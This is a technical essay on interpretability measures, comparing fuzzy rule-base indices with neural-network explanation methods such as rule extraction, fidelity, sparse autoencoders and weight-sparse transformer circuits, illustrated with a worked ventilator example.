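Experiments outside the fuzzy literature have measured both how well people can use a model and what they think of it. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary IF-THEN rules, and rules whose conditions contain linear formulas. Participants used these to solve problems, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, response time and confidence. Decision tables did significantly better on all three measures, and most participants also found them easiest to use.

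This supports the suspicion that the nine-rule ventilator is easier to read as a table than as a list of sentences. Layout might even matter more than length. A fair comparison of the five-rule and nine-rule versions would have to present each in its best layout, which is probably the table for the nine-rule version.

Lage and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, varied the rules in decision sets, which are collections of IF-THEN rules with sharp conditions, in two invented domains. Participants worked out what the model would recommend, checked a given recommendation, and decided whether a change to the input would alter the outcome. Newly defined concepts slowed people down more than repeated mentions of the same variable, and the pattern was consistent across tasks and domains.

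Total rule length can improve when a designer adds the kind of complexity that slowed these readers most. Suppose a designer defines STUFFY as "T is MEDIUM and H is HIGH" and uses the word in ten rules. Each rule then has one condition where it had two, and the definition adds two conditions, so the total falls by eight. But readers have to look up or remember what STUFFY means every time it appears, unless caretakers already use the word in that sense. A measure for layered fuzzy systems should probably count intermediate concepts separately, which neither total rule length nor the extended Nauck index does.

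Being able to predict a model's output differs from knowing when the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested both abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports several experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result.

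People who could see the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the details of the calculation overloaded people and drew their attention away from the apartment's unusual features.

The same thing could happen with the ventilator if its humidity sensor were stuck at 100 per cent in a dry room at 20 degrees. A caretaker who knows the rules can correctly predict full power, and the reason, medium temperature and high humidity, sounds sensible. She may not think to check whether the room is humid. Someone who knew only that the ventilator was running at full power in a dry room might discover the fault sooner.

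These experiments don't test fuzzy indices directly, but they suggest that a single index can't track every aspect of interpretability. People predicted a model's output better when the model was short, but they were worse at catching its errors when they could see its internals. On some data, readers found longer rules more plausible. Designers should therefore decide what the reader needs to do before choosing a measure. Error detection probably matters most for someone who has to approve individual decisions, and none of the common fuzzy indices was designed to measure it.

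Such a reader may also need an explanation of one decision instead of the whole rule base. *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* observes that fuzzy classifiers can usually explain only the class they predicted. It introduces methods for explaining the alternatives, and argues that people need to evaluate them because the user makes the final decision. For the ventilator, such an explanation might be "ventilation is HALF, but it would be FULL if the humidity were HIGH". A system with long, complicated rules could produce the same explanation, so measures of the rule base can't determine how useful the explanation is.

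### Hüllermeier's critique

In part of his 2017 paper, Hüllermeier criticizes what he calls the myth of interpretability. Fuzzy researchers often present interpretability as a core advantage of their models. He first argues that this claim has little scientific support, partly because interpretability is hard to measure objectively. He thinks people take it for granted that rules are easier to understand than formulas. The apartment experiments give some reason to share his doubt. They didn't include rules, but they show that people can learn to predict a short formula's output.

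He accepts that fuzzy logic can help people build interpretable models. But he argues, for several reasons, that fuzzy models a program learns from data are "not at all more interpretable than any other type of model" and often less so.

A reader may understand each rule but not the rule base as a whole. An accurate model typically needs many rules, which can interact in complicated ways. Fuzzy systems often add rule weights and elaborate procedures for combining the rules' outputs. Hüllermeier sees a similar problem in decision trees, which people praise as highly interpretable although accurate ones in real applications often have hundreds of nodes.

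How serious this is depends on the problem. A person can probably understand the two rules that worked well on the diabetes data, even with weights, but Hüllermeier also has much larger problems in mind, with hundreds or thousands of variables.

Layers might reduce the number of rules, but he warns that they could make fuzzy systems even less interpretable. In the Naples rankings, the experts clearly preferred the parallel systems to the flat ones but saw little advantage in the chains, which suggests that he is right about some layered systems and wrong about others.

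His second reason is that even if someone finds a label for a fitted set, different users may understand it differently. This makes it hard to present the model at all, because the technical details of the membership functions may overwhelm users, and showing only words requires finding words that fit.

He also thinks it matters who built the model. An expert who writes a rule base already has something close to it in mind, and it usually has only a few inputs, so we can reasonably assume the expert understands it. Someone who receives a model from a program has neither advantage. Experience with expert-written systems such as Assilian's steam engine controller is therefore weak evidence of whether people will understand learned ones.

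### Designing for interpretability and checking it

The best reply is that interpretability has to be designed into a system and then checked, as fuzzy researchers had argued well before 2017. In their 2011 editorial for a *Special issue on interpretable fuzzy systems*, Alonso and Magdalena write that fuzzy logic favours interpretability but can't guarantee it, and that designers must impose constraints throughout the design process. Alonso and colleagues even concede much of Hüllermeier's point, writing that learning algorithms driven by accuracy often produce unintelligible models, which are no easier to interpret than neural networks.

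The two sides therefore agree that careless learning destroys interpretability, and disagree mainly about how much of it careful design can preserve. The reply answers the objection about fitted sets well. If a program may move the peak of MEDIUM only a few degrees from a position the user has accepted, neither an outlier nor an unusual sample can turn MEDIUM into a different concept. The reply also partly solves the problem of interacting rules, since a designer can forbid rule weights, limit the number of rules and choose an inference procedure that readers can follow. This works best when a small rule base is accurate enough. If a problem needs hundreds of rules, no constraint will make them easy to understand.

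The problem of shared meaning is harder. One approach is to ask people what the words mean to them. According to Razak and colleagues, Balazs and Kóczy interviewed users about how they understood "hot" and proposed building fuzzy sets and rules from such answers. The words then suit the people who took part, but those people may disagree with each other.

Giving every reader a personal vocabulary doesn't solve this. Suppose we redefine HIGH to suit the caretaker who considers 30 degrees fully HIGH, and narrow MEDIUM to match. At 29 degrees and 50 per cent humidity, the ventilator then runs at full power instead of half power. A colleague with a different idea of HIGH would get different behaviour from the same five rules. The building can have only one ventilation policy, so at least one of them has to learn someone else's meaning of HIGH.

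Hüllermeier's complaint about evidence also still applies. Researchers have mostly checked interpretability by calculating indices, and an index that nobody has compared with readers' judgments isn't evidence that readers understand the system. The serial systems scored far better than the flat ones on the extended Nauck index, but the experts in the Naples rankings saw little difference between them, which is a reason for caution. Hüllermeier gives good arguments for his own claim that learned fuzzy systems are often less interpretable than other models, but he doesn't report testing it with readers either.

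Researchers need to choose the cases for such a test with some care. Suppose caretakers study the ventilator's rules and then predict its setting for 20 random combinations of temperature and humidity. The strongest rule and the vote disagree for only about 3 per cent of inputs, so it is more likely than not that none of the 20 cases would include such a disagreement. A caretaker who misunderstands how the rules combine could then predict all 20 settings correctly. The researchers would have to include some of these disagreements deliberately, along with a few cases in which the ventilator's decision is plainly wrong.

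## Rewriting neural networks as rules

Every interpretability measure for fuzzy systems takes a list of IF-THEN rules as input. A neural network contains no such list, so anyone who wants to calculate its total rule length or Nauck index must first convert it into rules, exactly or approximately. A network consists of layers of units. A typical unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. The units between the network's input and output are called hidden units.

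### Radial basis function networks

Radial basis function networks are the neural networks most similar to fuzzy systems. Each hidden unit has a centre, a particular combination of input values, and responds more strongly the closer the input is to that centre. A Gaussian unit's response is exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the curve. The network multiplies each response by a constant, then adds or averages the results.

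Jang and Sun (1993), in *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, showed that such a network and a fuzzy system compute the same function under "some minor restrictions". There are five of them:

1. The network has one hidden unit for each rule.
2. The THEN part of each rule is a constant.
3. The membership functions within a rule are Gaussian curves of the same width.
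4. The system computes "and" as a product.
5. The network and the fuzzy system combine their results in the same way, by a weighted sum or a weighted average.

The fourth condition matters because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

exp(−(x₁ − c₁)²/σ²) × exp(−(x₂ − c₂)²/σ²) = exp(−((x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)²)/σ²)

The left side is the firing strength of a rule with two conditions, and the right side is the response of a hidden unit centred at (c₁, c₂). Suppose the ventilator's temperature and humidity are both scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that 24 degrees becomes 0.6 and 70 per cent becomes 0.7, and both MEDIUM sets are Gaussians with centre 0.5 and width 0.25. The memberships are 0.85 and 0.53, and their product, the firing strength, is 0.45. The squared distance from the centre is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, so the hidden unit's response is exp(−0.05/0.0625), also 0.45. Taking the minimum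 of the memberships instead of their product would give 0.53, which doesn't match the hidden unit's response.

The five-rule ventilator doesn't qualify for the exact translation, even with Gaussian sets, because its rules for low and high temperature ignore humidity, while the distance from a centre depends on both inputs. The nine-rule version qualifies, but it has more than twice as many conditions.

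In *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998) pointed out a sixth condition, that no two rules may share a fuzzy set. Their example has two inputs with two sets each, and four rules. The corresponding network has four hidden units, whose centres form a rectangle because the rules share sets. Training moves each centre independently, so they no longer form a rectangle. Converting the network back into rules takes eight fuzzy sets instead of four, and the label "hot" would have two definitions on the same temperature scale.

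In the nine-rule ventilator, the six sets would become 18, with nine on each variable. The number of rules and the total rule length would stay the same, but the partition factor in Nauck's index would fall from 1/2 to 1/8.

Andersen and colleagues suggest keeping the centres on a grid during training and allowing a separate width for each input. In a published reply, Jang said that the original result concerned only the calculation from input to output, not training, and that a designer could give every rule its own sets. He is right about the mathematics, but most of the fuzzy measures of words assume that a word has one meaning throughout the rule base. A system with nine separate versions of MEDIUM and its neighbouring terms violates that assumption.

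### ANFIS

Jang's ANFIS, which he also published in 1993, is a Takagi-Sugeno system laid out as a network from the start, so it needs no translation into rules. The first layer calculates the memberships, the second multiplies them to get each rule's firing strength, and the third divides each strength by the total. The fourth layer multiplies the result by the formula in the rule's THEN part, and the fifth adds these products. The output is the same weighted average that any Takagi-Sugeno system computes, and a person can name the step that each unit performs.

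The network layout makes the system easy to train. Back-propagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a neural network, works backwards through the layers from the error at the output to find how much each parameter contributed to it. Jang and Sun (1995), in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, explain that this method works for any smooth model with adjustable parameters. They treat neural networks and fuzzy systems as special cases of "adaptive networks", whose units may compute any function the designer chooses.

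ANFIS, like its extension X-ANFIS, alternates between fitting the THEN parts of the rules and moving the fuzzy sets. Only the second step needs gradients. When the sets are fixed, the output is linear in the numbers in the THEN parts, so least squares can find them all at once. According to Jang and Sun, combining least squares with gradients is generally much faster than using gradients alone.

A single gradient step is enough to show what training can do to the words. With constants of 0, 50 and 100, the ventilator's dial goes to 76 at 24 degrees and 70 per cent humidity. Suppose the caretaker set it to 60. The error is 16, and a step of a convenient size lowers each rule's constant by 16 times its firing strength:

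| Rule | Strength | Old constant | New constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| T MEDIUM and H MEDIUM gives HALF | 0.48 | 50 | 42.3 |
| T MEDIUM and H HIGH gives FULL | 0.32 | 100 | 94.9 |
| T HIGH gives FULL | 0.20 | 100 | 96.8 |

The dial now goes to 70, closer to the caretaker's choice. But the word FULL now stands for two different numbers, because each rule has its own constant. After thousands of such steps the two numbers could be far apart, and a printed rule base that still used one word for both would mislead readers.

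Jang and Sun see an advantage over neural networks in that a fuzzy system can start from an expert's rules. This helps when building a new model, but ANFIS can't be used to interpret a different kind of network that has already been trained.

### One rule for every hidden unit

Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, tackled ordinary networks directly. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer whose units use the sigmoid function,

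sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. Because a sigmoid stays high on one side, it can also serve as a membership function for a term such as "very large", as Jang and Sun had noted. Benítez and colleagues proved that the whole network equals a fuzzy system with one rule per hidden unit. The unit's weight towards the output becomes the constant in the THEN part, and the system adds up the constants, each multiplied by its rule's firing strength.

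The hard part is the IF part. A hidden unit applies the sigmoid to a sum of all its inputs, whereas a fuzzy rule has a separate condition for each input. Neither the product nor the minimum of separate sigmoids gives the sigmoid of a sum. Benítez and colleagues therefore joined the conditions with a different operator, the "interactive-or":

a ∗ b = ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

It works because the operator multiplies the odds of its two inputs, where the odds of a are a/(1 − a). If a = sigmoid(x), its odds are e^x. Combining sigmoid(x) and sigmoid(y) therefore gives odds of e^x × e^y = e^(x+y), which are the odds of sigmoid(x + y). Each further input multiplies the odds again.

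Suppose one hidden unit in a ventilator network computes

sigmoid(0.25 × (T − 20) − 0.025 × (H − 50))

At 24 degrees and 70 per cent humidity, temperature contributes 1 and humidity contributes −0.5. As separate conditions, "T is above about 20" holds to degree sigmoid(1) = 0.731 and "H is below about 50" to degree sigmoid(−0.5) = 0.378. The operator gives

0.2760 / (0.2760 + 0.1674) = 0.622

where 0.2760 is the product of the two degrees and 0.1674 is the product of their complements. The network adds first and gets sigmoid(0.5), which is also 0.622. The rule reproduces the unit exactly, for this input and every other.

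### Whether such a rule is readable

The result has the form of an ordinary fuzzy rule with two conditions, and it is counted as one in every measure based on counts. The problem is the interactive-or that joins the conditions. "And" never gives more than the smaller of two degrees, and "or" never gives less than the larger, but the interactive-or does neither consistently. Two conditions that each hold to degree 0.9 give about 0.99, two at 0.1 give about 0.01, and one at 0.9 with one at 0.1 gives 0.5.

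A reader who takes the interactive-or for "and" will make serious mistakes. If three conditions hold to degree 0.9 and a fourth to degree 0.01, "and" computed as a product gives about 0.007, so the rule would hardly fire. The interactive-or gives 0.88, because the three strong conditions outweigh the weak one. Repeating a condition also changes the result, which violates one of the laws of logic that Mencar and colleagues use to test fuzzy rules.

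The operator makes more sense as a way of weighing evidence. A degree above 0.5 counts in favour, a degree below 0.5 counts against, and 0.5 has no effect. People reason like this about whether a restaurant will be good, for example, so they could learn the operator. The objection is that a degree of 0.5 means "half true" in an ordinary fuzzy rule but "irrelevant" in a rule that uses this operator.

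The words in the conditions are also less informative than they look, because the network doesn't determine them. The conditions "T is above about 25" and "H is below about 100" describe the same hidden unit equally well. At 24 degrees and 70 per cent humidity, they hold to degrees 0.44 and 0.68, and the interactive-or again gives 0.622. The sum inside the sigmoid contains a single constant, −3.75, which can be divided between the two conditions in any way without changing the function. Leaving it as a separate third term produces "T is above about 0" and "H is below about 0", which would confuse a caretaker. No measure of cointension can determine which version is correct, since every version describes the unit equally well.

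There can also be too many rules to read. For example, a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 hidden units becomes 16,384 rules with 4,096 conditions each, or 67,108,864 conditions in total. Reading them nonstop at one per second would take more than two years. Because a sigmoid never reaches zero, every rule fires for every input, so a reader can't skip most of them when looking for the reason behind one output.

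The exact approach is even harder for deeper networks. The inputs of a second hidden layer are the outputs of the first, so the conditions in its rules would concern thousands of unnamed quantities, like "comb_skill 2" in the career adviser. A designer could try to remove these quantities with one flat list of rules about the original inputs, but that list would lack the network's hierarchical structure. Hüllermeier attributes the success of deep networks partly to this structure, which captures partial independence between variables, and he contrasts it with fuzzy rules that each cover a small, roughly rectangular region. The ventilator's hidden unit, for example, changes from low to high along a diagonal line across temperature and humidity, and ordinary rules would need many small rectangles to follow that line. Benítez and colleagues need only one rule because their operator isn't the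 ordinary "and".

### Shorter lists that imitate a network

Most people who want rules from a neural network accept an approximation. In 1995, Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle surveyed the existing extraction methods. They distinguished between methods that derive rules from a network's individual units and weights and those that use only its inputs and outputs. They also listed four qualities of the extracted rules: accuracy on new cases, fidelity to the network, consistency between training runs, and comprehensibility, which they measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule.

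TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It grows a decision tree from the network's answers instead of the true ones. When too few training cases reach a branch, it generates artificial cases and runs them through the network. It first extends the tree where it expects the greatest gain in fidelity to the network. TREPAN can also use tests such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". Writing this test as ordinary rules takes three rules with two conditions each, which doubles the number of conditions from three to six even though the tree is the same.

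Fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules reproduce the network's answer:

fidelity = (cases in which the rules and the network agree) / (all cases)

Fidelity measures how often a rule list gives the same answer as the network, unlike accuracy, which compares answers with the truth. If a network is right in 90 per cent of cases and a rule list has a fidelity of 95 per cent, the list's accuracy can lie anywhere between 85 and 95 per cent. A list can be more accurate than the network it is supposed to describe, but only by giving different answers from the network in some cases.

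Suppose a neural network has learned to run the ventilator exactly as the original five rules do when the controller adds up the strengths for each setting. Here are four lists that someone might extract from it, with all combinations of temperature and humidity equally likely:

| Extracted list | Conditions | Nauck's index | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rules, strengths added up | 8 | 0.19 | 100% |
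| Five rules, strongest rule wins | 8 | 0.19 | 97% |
| Nine rules, strongest rule wins | 18 | 0.08 | 91% |
| Three rules about temperature only | 3 | 0.50 | 68% |

The list with the best index gives the wrong setting for almost a third of inputs. Its score of 0.50 is correct for its three rules but doesn't apply to the network, because the formula uses no information about the network. An extraction program could produce the same three rules from a network with fifty weights or one with fifty billion, and the index would be 0.50 both times. If a researcher may lower fidelity without limit, any network can receive an excellent score. For example, the single rule "ventilation is FULL" has no conditions to read and still agrees with the ventilator network on about 41 per cent of inputs.

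Reporting fidelity next to the index helps, but fidelity also depends on the cases used to measure it. The three temperature rules would agree with the network every time in a building that always stays below 10 degrees, but only half the time in one that always stays at 20 degrees, if all humidities were equally likely. A rule list can also give the same answers as the network for different reasons. If the humid days in the test data were also the hot days, a rule about heat would match a network that responded only to humidity, but the two would disagree on a cold, humid day.

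Rudin goes further and argues that an explanation which agrees with a model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, so people can't know when to trust it. Her argument is strongest for individual decisions, because an explanation that fits most patients may be wrong for the patient concerned. A list of rules with 90 per cent fidelity may well be useful for getting a rough idea of what a network has learned, as long as nobody reports the length of the list as a property of the network.

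### A fuzzy model that learns from a recurrent one

An alternative to explaining a neural network is to replace it. Researchers at the University of Coimbra trained a readable fuzzy model to imitate a complex one, according to the Portuguese news site Observador. The teacher, NFN-LSTM, combines fuzzy logic with a Long Short-Term Memory network, a recurrent network that keeps an internal memory of earlier inputs. The student, NFN-MOD, is simpler and has no such memory, so it compensates by using functions of delayed inputs, meaning readings from earlier moments.

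The team tested the method with real data from a sulphur recovery unit and from cement milling. The researchers say the student reproduced the teacher's behaviour with high precision in both cases and showed which factors influenced critical events, such as peaks in harmful gas emissions. Observador gives no figures for this precision, the size of the rule base or any test with plant operators, although the stated aim is to increase operators' trust. The teacher already contains fuzzy logic, so it may be easier for a fuzzy student to match than an ordinary recurrent network would be.

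When delayed inputs replace memory, the added complexity depends on where they appear in the rules. If the ventilator's rules also used the three previous readings of each sensor in their conditions, two variables would become eight, and a full grid with three terms per variable would grow from nine rules to 6,561. Putting the delayed inputs in the formulas of the THEN parts would leave the number of rules unchanged, and total rule length would not include the added complexity if it counted only conditions.

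Fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules match the neural network's output, matters when the network stays in control of the plant and the rules only explain it, because every disagreement is then a false explanation. If operators run the plant with the rules instead, fidelity hardly matters, and they can judge the rules by their own accuracy. For quantities such as gas concentrations, the two outputs will rarely match exactly, so researchers have to measure how far apart they are instead of counting matches.

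### Rules for attention in a language model

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues looked for rules inside GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is a transformer, which reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and uses components called attention heads to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Friedman and colleagues first used sparse autoencoders to break each head's inputs and outputs into separate features, then searched for rules that predict when an output feature is active.

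Two scores determine this. The attention score measures how strongly a feature of the current token draws attention to a feature of an earlier one. The value score measures how much that earlier feature raises or lowers the output feature. The head adds up the value scores of all the tokens, weighted by their shares of attention, and these shares always sum to 1:

share of token i = e^(score of i) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

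This calculation yields three kinds of rule. In a skip-gram rule, an earlier token and the current one together activate a feature. For example, one first-layer feature activates when "then" appears somewhere after "If". In an absence rule, a further token suppresses the feature. Another feature activates when "://" is followed by "com", as in a web address, but much less if the text contains "twitter". In a counting rule, the activation depends on how often something occurs. One such feature tends to activate more strongly when "games" appears several times.

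The absence rule works mainly by competition for attention. Suppose, with invented scores, that "://" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1, and that the rest of the text counts as one token with 0 for both. Then "://" gets 88 per cent of the attention, and the activation is 0.88. If "twitter" is added with an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.2, it takes 71 per cent of the attention. The share of "://" falls to 26 per cent and the activation to 0.12.

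Researchers usually interpret features by looking at the texts that activate them most. An absence rule is hard to find that way, because the texts that would reveal it are the ones in which the feature does not activate. This is probably the best argument for writing rules. To confirm the effect, Friedman and colleagues put one to four copies of a suppressing word in front of texts that had activated a first-layer feature, and the average activation fell as they added copies. They are inconsistent about how many features have such words, giving over a quarter of first-layer features in one place, over a third in another, and a majority of features elsewhere. Each figure comes from a rough check that considered only the highest-scoring pair of tokens for each feature.

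The main experiment measured how well skip-gram rules alone predict whether a feature is active. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues ranked 10,000 pairs of input features by importance, either by multiplying their scores or by using gradients, and kept the top pairs. They predicted that the output feature would be active if any of these pairs occurred. They tested 100 features from every head and found that around 100 rules describe a majority of features well. Predictions were generally worse in higher layers, which also needed more rules.

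They report precision, the share of predicted activations that occur, and recall, the share of actual activations that the rules predict, rather than a single fidelity figure. Gradients gave higher recall with few rules, but lower precision. Reporting both measures is sensible because, by their convention, a rule list that predicts nothing has a precision of 1, and its failure is visible only in its recall of 0.

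The test cases made the task easier than ordinary text would have. For each feature, they consisted of the 100 passages with the strongest activation and 100 random passages with none, split equally between training and evaluation. They left out weak activations, which are presumably harder to predict. They also contained as many active as inactive cases, although most features are rarely active. A rule list that catches 90 per cent of activations and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other cases would have a precision of 90 per cent in a balanced test, but only about 8 per cent on text in which the feature is active 1 per cent of the time.

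In the first layer, these rules have an advantage over many learned fuzzy rules because their conditions refer to actual tokens, such as "If", which have clear boundaries. Deeper in the model, the conditions refer to features that themselves need an explanation, and Friedman and colleagues can trace these features back to tokens only by ignoring the layers between the attention layers. In every layer, the THEN part identifies a feature only by number, so a person still has to look at examples to decide what the feature stands for.

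The rules also can't be understood one at a time, because skip-gram and absence rules that apply to the same text blend into one activation, just as the dyeing expert's general rule and its exception do in a fuzzy system. A list of 100 skip-gram rules has 200 conditions, compared with eight for the ventilator, and it predicts only whether one feature is active. With 100 rules for each of the 14,400 features in the experiment, which are spread across GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, there would be 1.44 million rules and 2.88 million conditions. Those rules still wouldn't describe how the features combine to produce the next word.

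## Applying the measures to today's neural networks

Silva and colleagues reviewed fuzzy systems alongside machine learning in 2019. They found that researchers had always designed methods for evaluating interpretability around one kind of model, whose characteristics determined what was worth measuring. People who study large neural networks have since developed measures of their own, many of which resemble the fuzzy ones. The pairs in this table are only an analogy, and researchers in neither field proposed them:

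| Measure of a fuzzy system | Counterpart in a large network |
|---|---|
| Number of rules | Number of features in a dictionary, or size of a circuit |
| Conditions per rule | Connections per unit |
| Rules firing at once | Features active on each token |
| Coverage | Reconstruction error |
| Distinguishability | Feature splitting and absorption |
| Cointension | How well a written explanation predicts a feature's activity |

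### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, called activations. *ESSI* (2026) explains that a single unit, which produces one of these numbers, often responds to seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, or combination of activations.

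Suppose a network has only two units but keeps track of whether a room is cold, humid or smoky. It could use these directions:

- COLD = (1, 0)
- HUMID = (−0.5, 0.87)
- SMOKY = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit responds to all three features, and the second unit's activation rises in humid rooms and falls in smoky ones. Each direction has a simple name, unlike the two units.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions from the activations alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its standard form:

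h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the list of activations, h is a much longer list of feature activities, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activities)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, so most features are zero for any given token. The directions in W_D form the dictionary.

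Suppose an autoencoder has found the three directions and uses them in both W_E and W_D. A very humid room produces the activations (−1, 1.73), which is twice HUMID. Multiplying by the three directions gives −1, 2 and −1, and ReLU turns this into 0, 2 and 0, which is correct. A room that is both cold and humid produces (0.5, 0.87), and the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These are the right two features but at half their strength, because the directions interfere with each other. The method therefore works best when few features are active at once.

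A dictionary lists concepts but doesn't show how the network computes with them. To learn that, researchers look for circuits, the parts of a network that perform a particular task. A circuit consists of nodes, such as individual units, and the edges that connect them. Circuits resemble rule bases more than dictionaries do.

Circuits in ordinary language models tend to be too large to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at OpenAI to train models with smaller circuits. After every training step, the program keeps only the largest weights in each part of the model and sets the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

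Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the average loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. It froze all other nodes at their average activation. Their main interpretability measure was the number of edges in the remaining circuit, averaged over the tasks.

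The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on the training task. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed, so the model depends on these few nodes.

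### Numbers of features and connections

Fuzzy indices generally count extra rules against a system, but a sparse autoencoder can be easier to interpret when its dictionary has more features. Karvonen and colleagues trained and compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types, mostly on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 features to 65,000, reconstruction and the scores for written explanations generally improved. This makes sense if features in a larger dictionary are narrower and so easier to describe.

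The size of a feature dictionary is not analogous to a rule count because nobody reads the whole dictionary. Reading 65,536 features at one minute each would take 27 forty-hour weeks. People look up the features that are active in a text they care about, so the dictionary's total length matters little to them.

Circuit size is a better counterpart to rule count, since researchers do read whole circuits. But it has the same weakness, because it depends on how someone writes the circuit down. Gao and colleagues' program left in some nodes that hardly mattered, which they removed by hand. In one circuit they also combined several apparently redundant nodes. This is like merging the ventilator's three rules for cold rooms into one, but riskier. The merged rule demonstrably computes the same thing as the original three, whereas Gao and colleagues warn that combining nodes can hide superposition.

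A circuit also describes only one task at one level of accuracy. A language model has no total comparable to the ventilator's eight conditions, only an average circuit size over the tasks someone has chosen. Gao and colleagues expect complex behaviour in more capable models to require extremely large circuits, even if everything goes well.

The number of connections per unit corresponds to the number of conditions per rule. If a unit could take input from 4,096 others and one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, it takes input from about four, which is a manageable number of conditions even for a fuzzy rule. The four main components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think someone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit for counting brackets,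 whose main components have 283 connections.

A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights (weights of zero need no explanation), far more than in ordinary models. This supports the idea that short lists of connections are easier to understand, although the same weight can do different things in different circuits.

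Having 30 connections in a neural network can mean something different from having 30 conditions in a fuzzy rule, because connections and conditions combine differently. If "and" is a product, a rule with 30 conditions would hardly ever fire strongly, but a weighted sum of 30 inputs works well. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes image classifiers that choose a class from a weighted sum of named concepts, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, and presents their decisions as interpretable. Few fuzzy researchers would call a rule with 30 conditions interpretable. Someone reading a sum also needs to know the size and sign of each weight, since one large weight and 29 tiny ones are much easier to follow than 30 equal ones.

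### Features active at once

The average number of features active on a token, written L0, is defined almost exactly like the average number of rules firing at an input, but its values are usually much larger. An average of 2.24 rules fire at an input for the five-rule ventilator, while researchers usually train sparse autoencoders with an L0 between 20 and 200.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often makes features easier to interpret, but a higher one improves reconstruction. They suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. Understanding a single token may therefore require combining a hundred features, which represent the activations at only one layer. The remaining layers still have to turn those activations into an answer, whereas the ventilator's firing rules lead directly to a setting.

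L0 is also easy to improve without making the features any clearer. Some autoencoders keep only the k most active features, so the designer chooses L0 in advance. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. It would need a separate feature for every possible list of activations. In a fuzzy system, this would be like writing a separate rule for every input. Only one rule would fire for each input, but the rule base would be useless to a reader.

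Description length, which Kola Ayonrinde and co-workers proposed as a measure for sparse autoencoders in 2024, deals with this by charging for the dictionary as well as for the active features. Suppose 50 features are active on a token. Identifying them takes

log₂(number of ways to choose 50 features from the dictionary)

bits, which is about 385 for a dictionary of 4,096 features and 586 for one of 65,536. For the larger dictionary to match the smaller one on this part of the cost, it would have to manage with about 31 active features. With a separate feature for each of a billion tokens, identifying the active one would take only 30 bits, but the description would also have to include a billion directions.

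This is probably the most principled way to combine the number of features with the number active, but it has not become a standard score. Karvonen, Ayonrinde and Rager explored a version of it for SAEBench, but the benchmark's eight measures don't include one. Short descriptions also may not be easy to read. Gao and colleagues note that the number of bits needed to specify which weights are nonzero grows roughly with the number of nonzero weights times the logarithm of the total number of weights. When they enlarged a model but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, this part of its description got longer, yet its circuits got smaller.

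### Coverage and reconstruction

A dictionary has the equivalent of coverage if its features can represent whatever the network represents. Researchers usually check this by measuring the reconstruction error. One common score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always giving the average.

Another score, loss recovered, measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activations:

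loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's normal loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace the activations. If these are 2, 2.4 and 10, loss recovered is 0.95. Unlike explained variance, this ignores errors that make no difference to the model's predictions.

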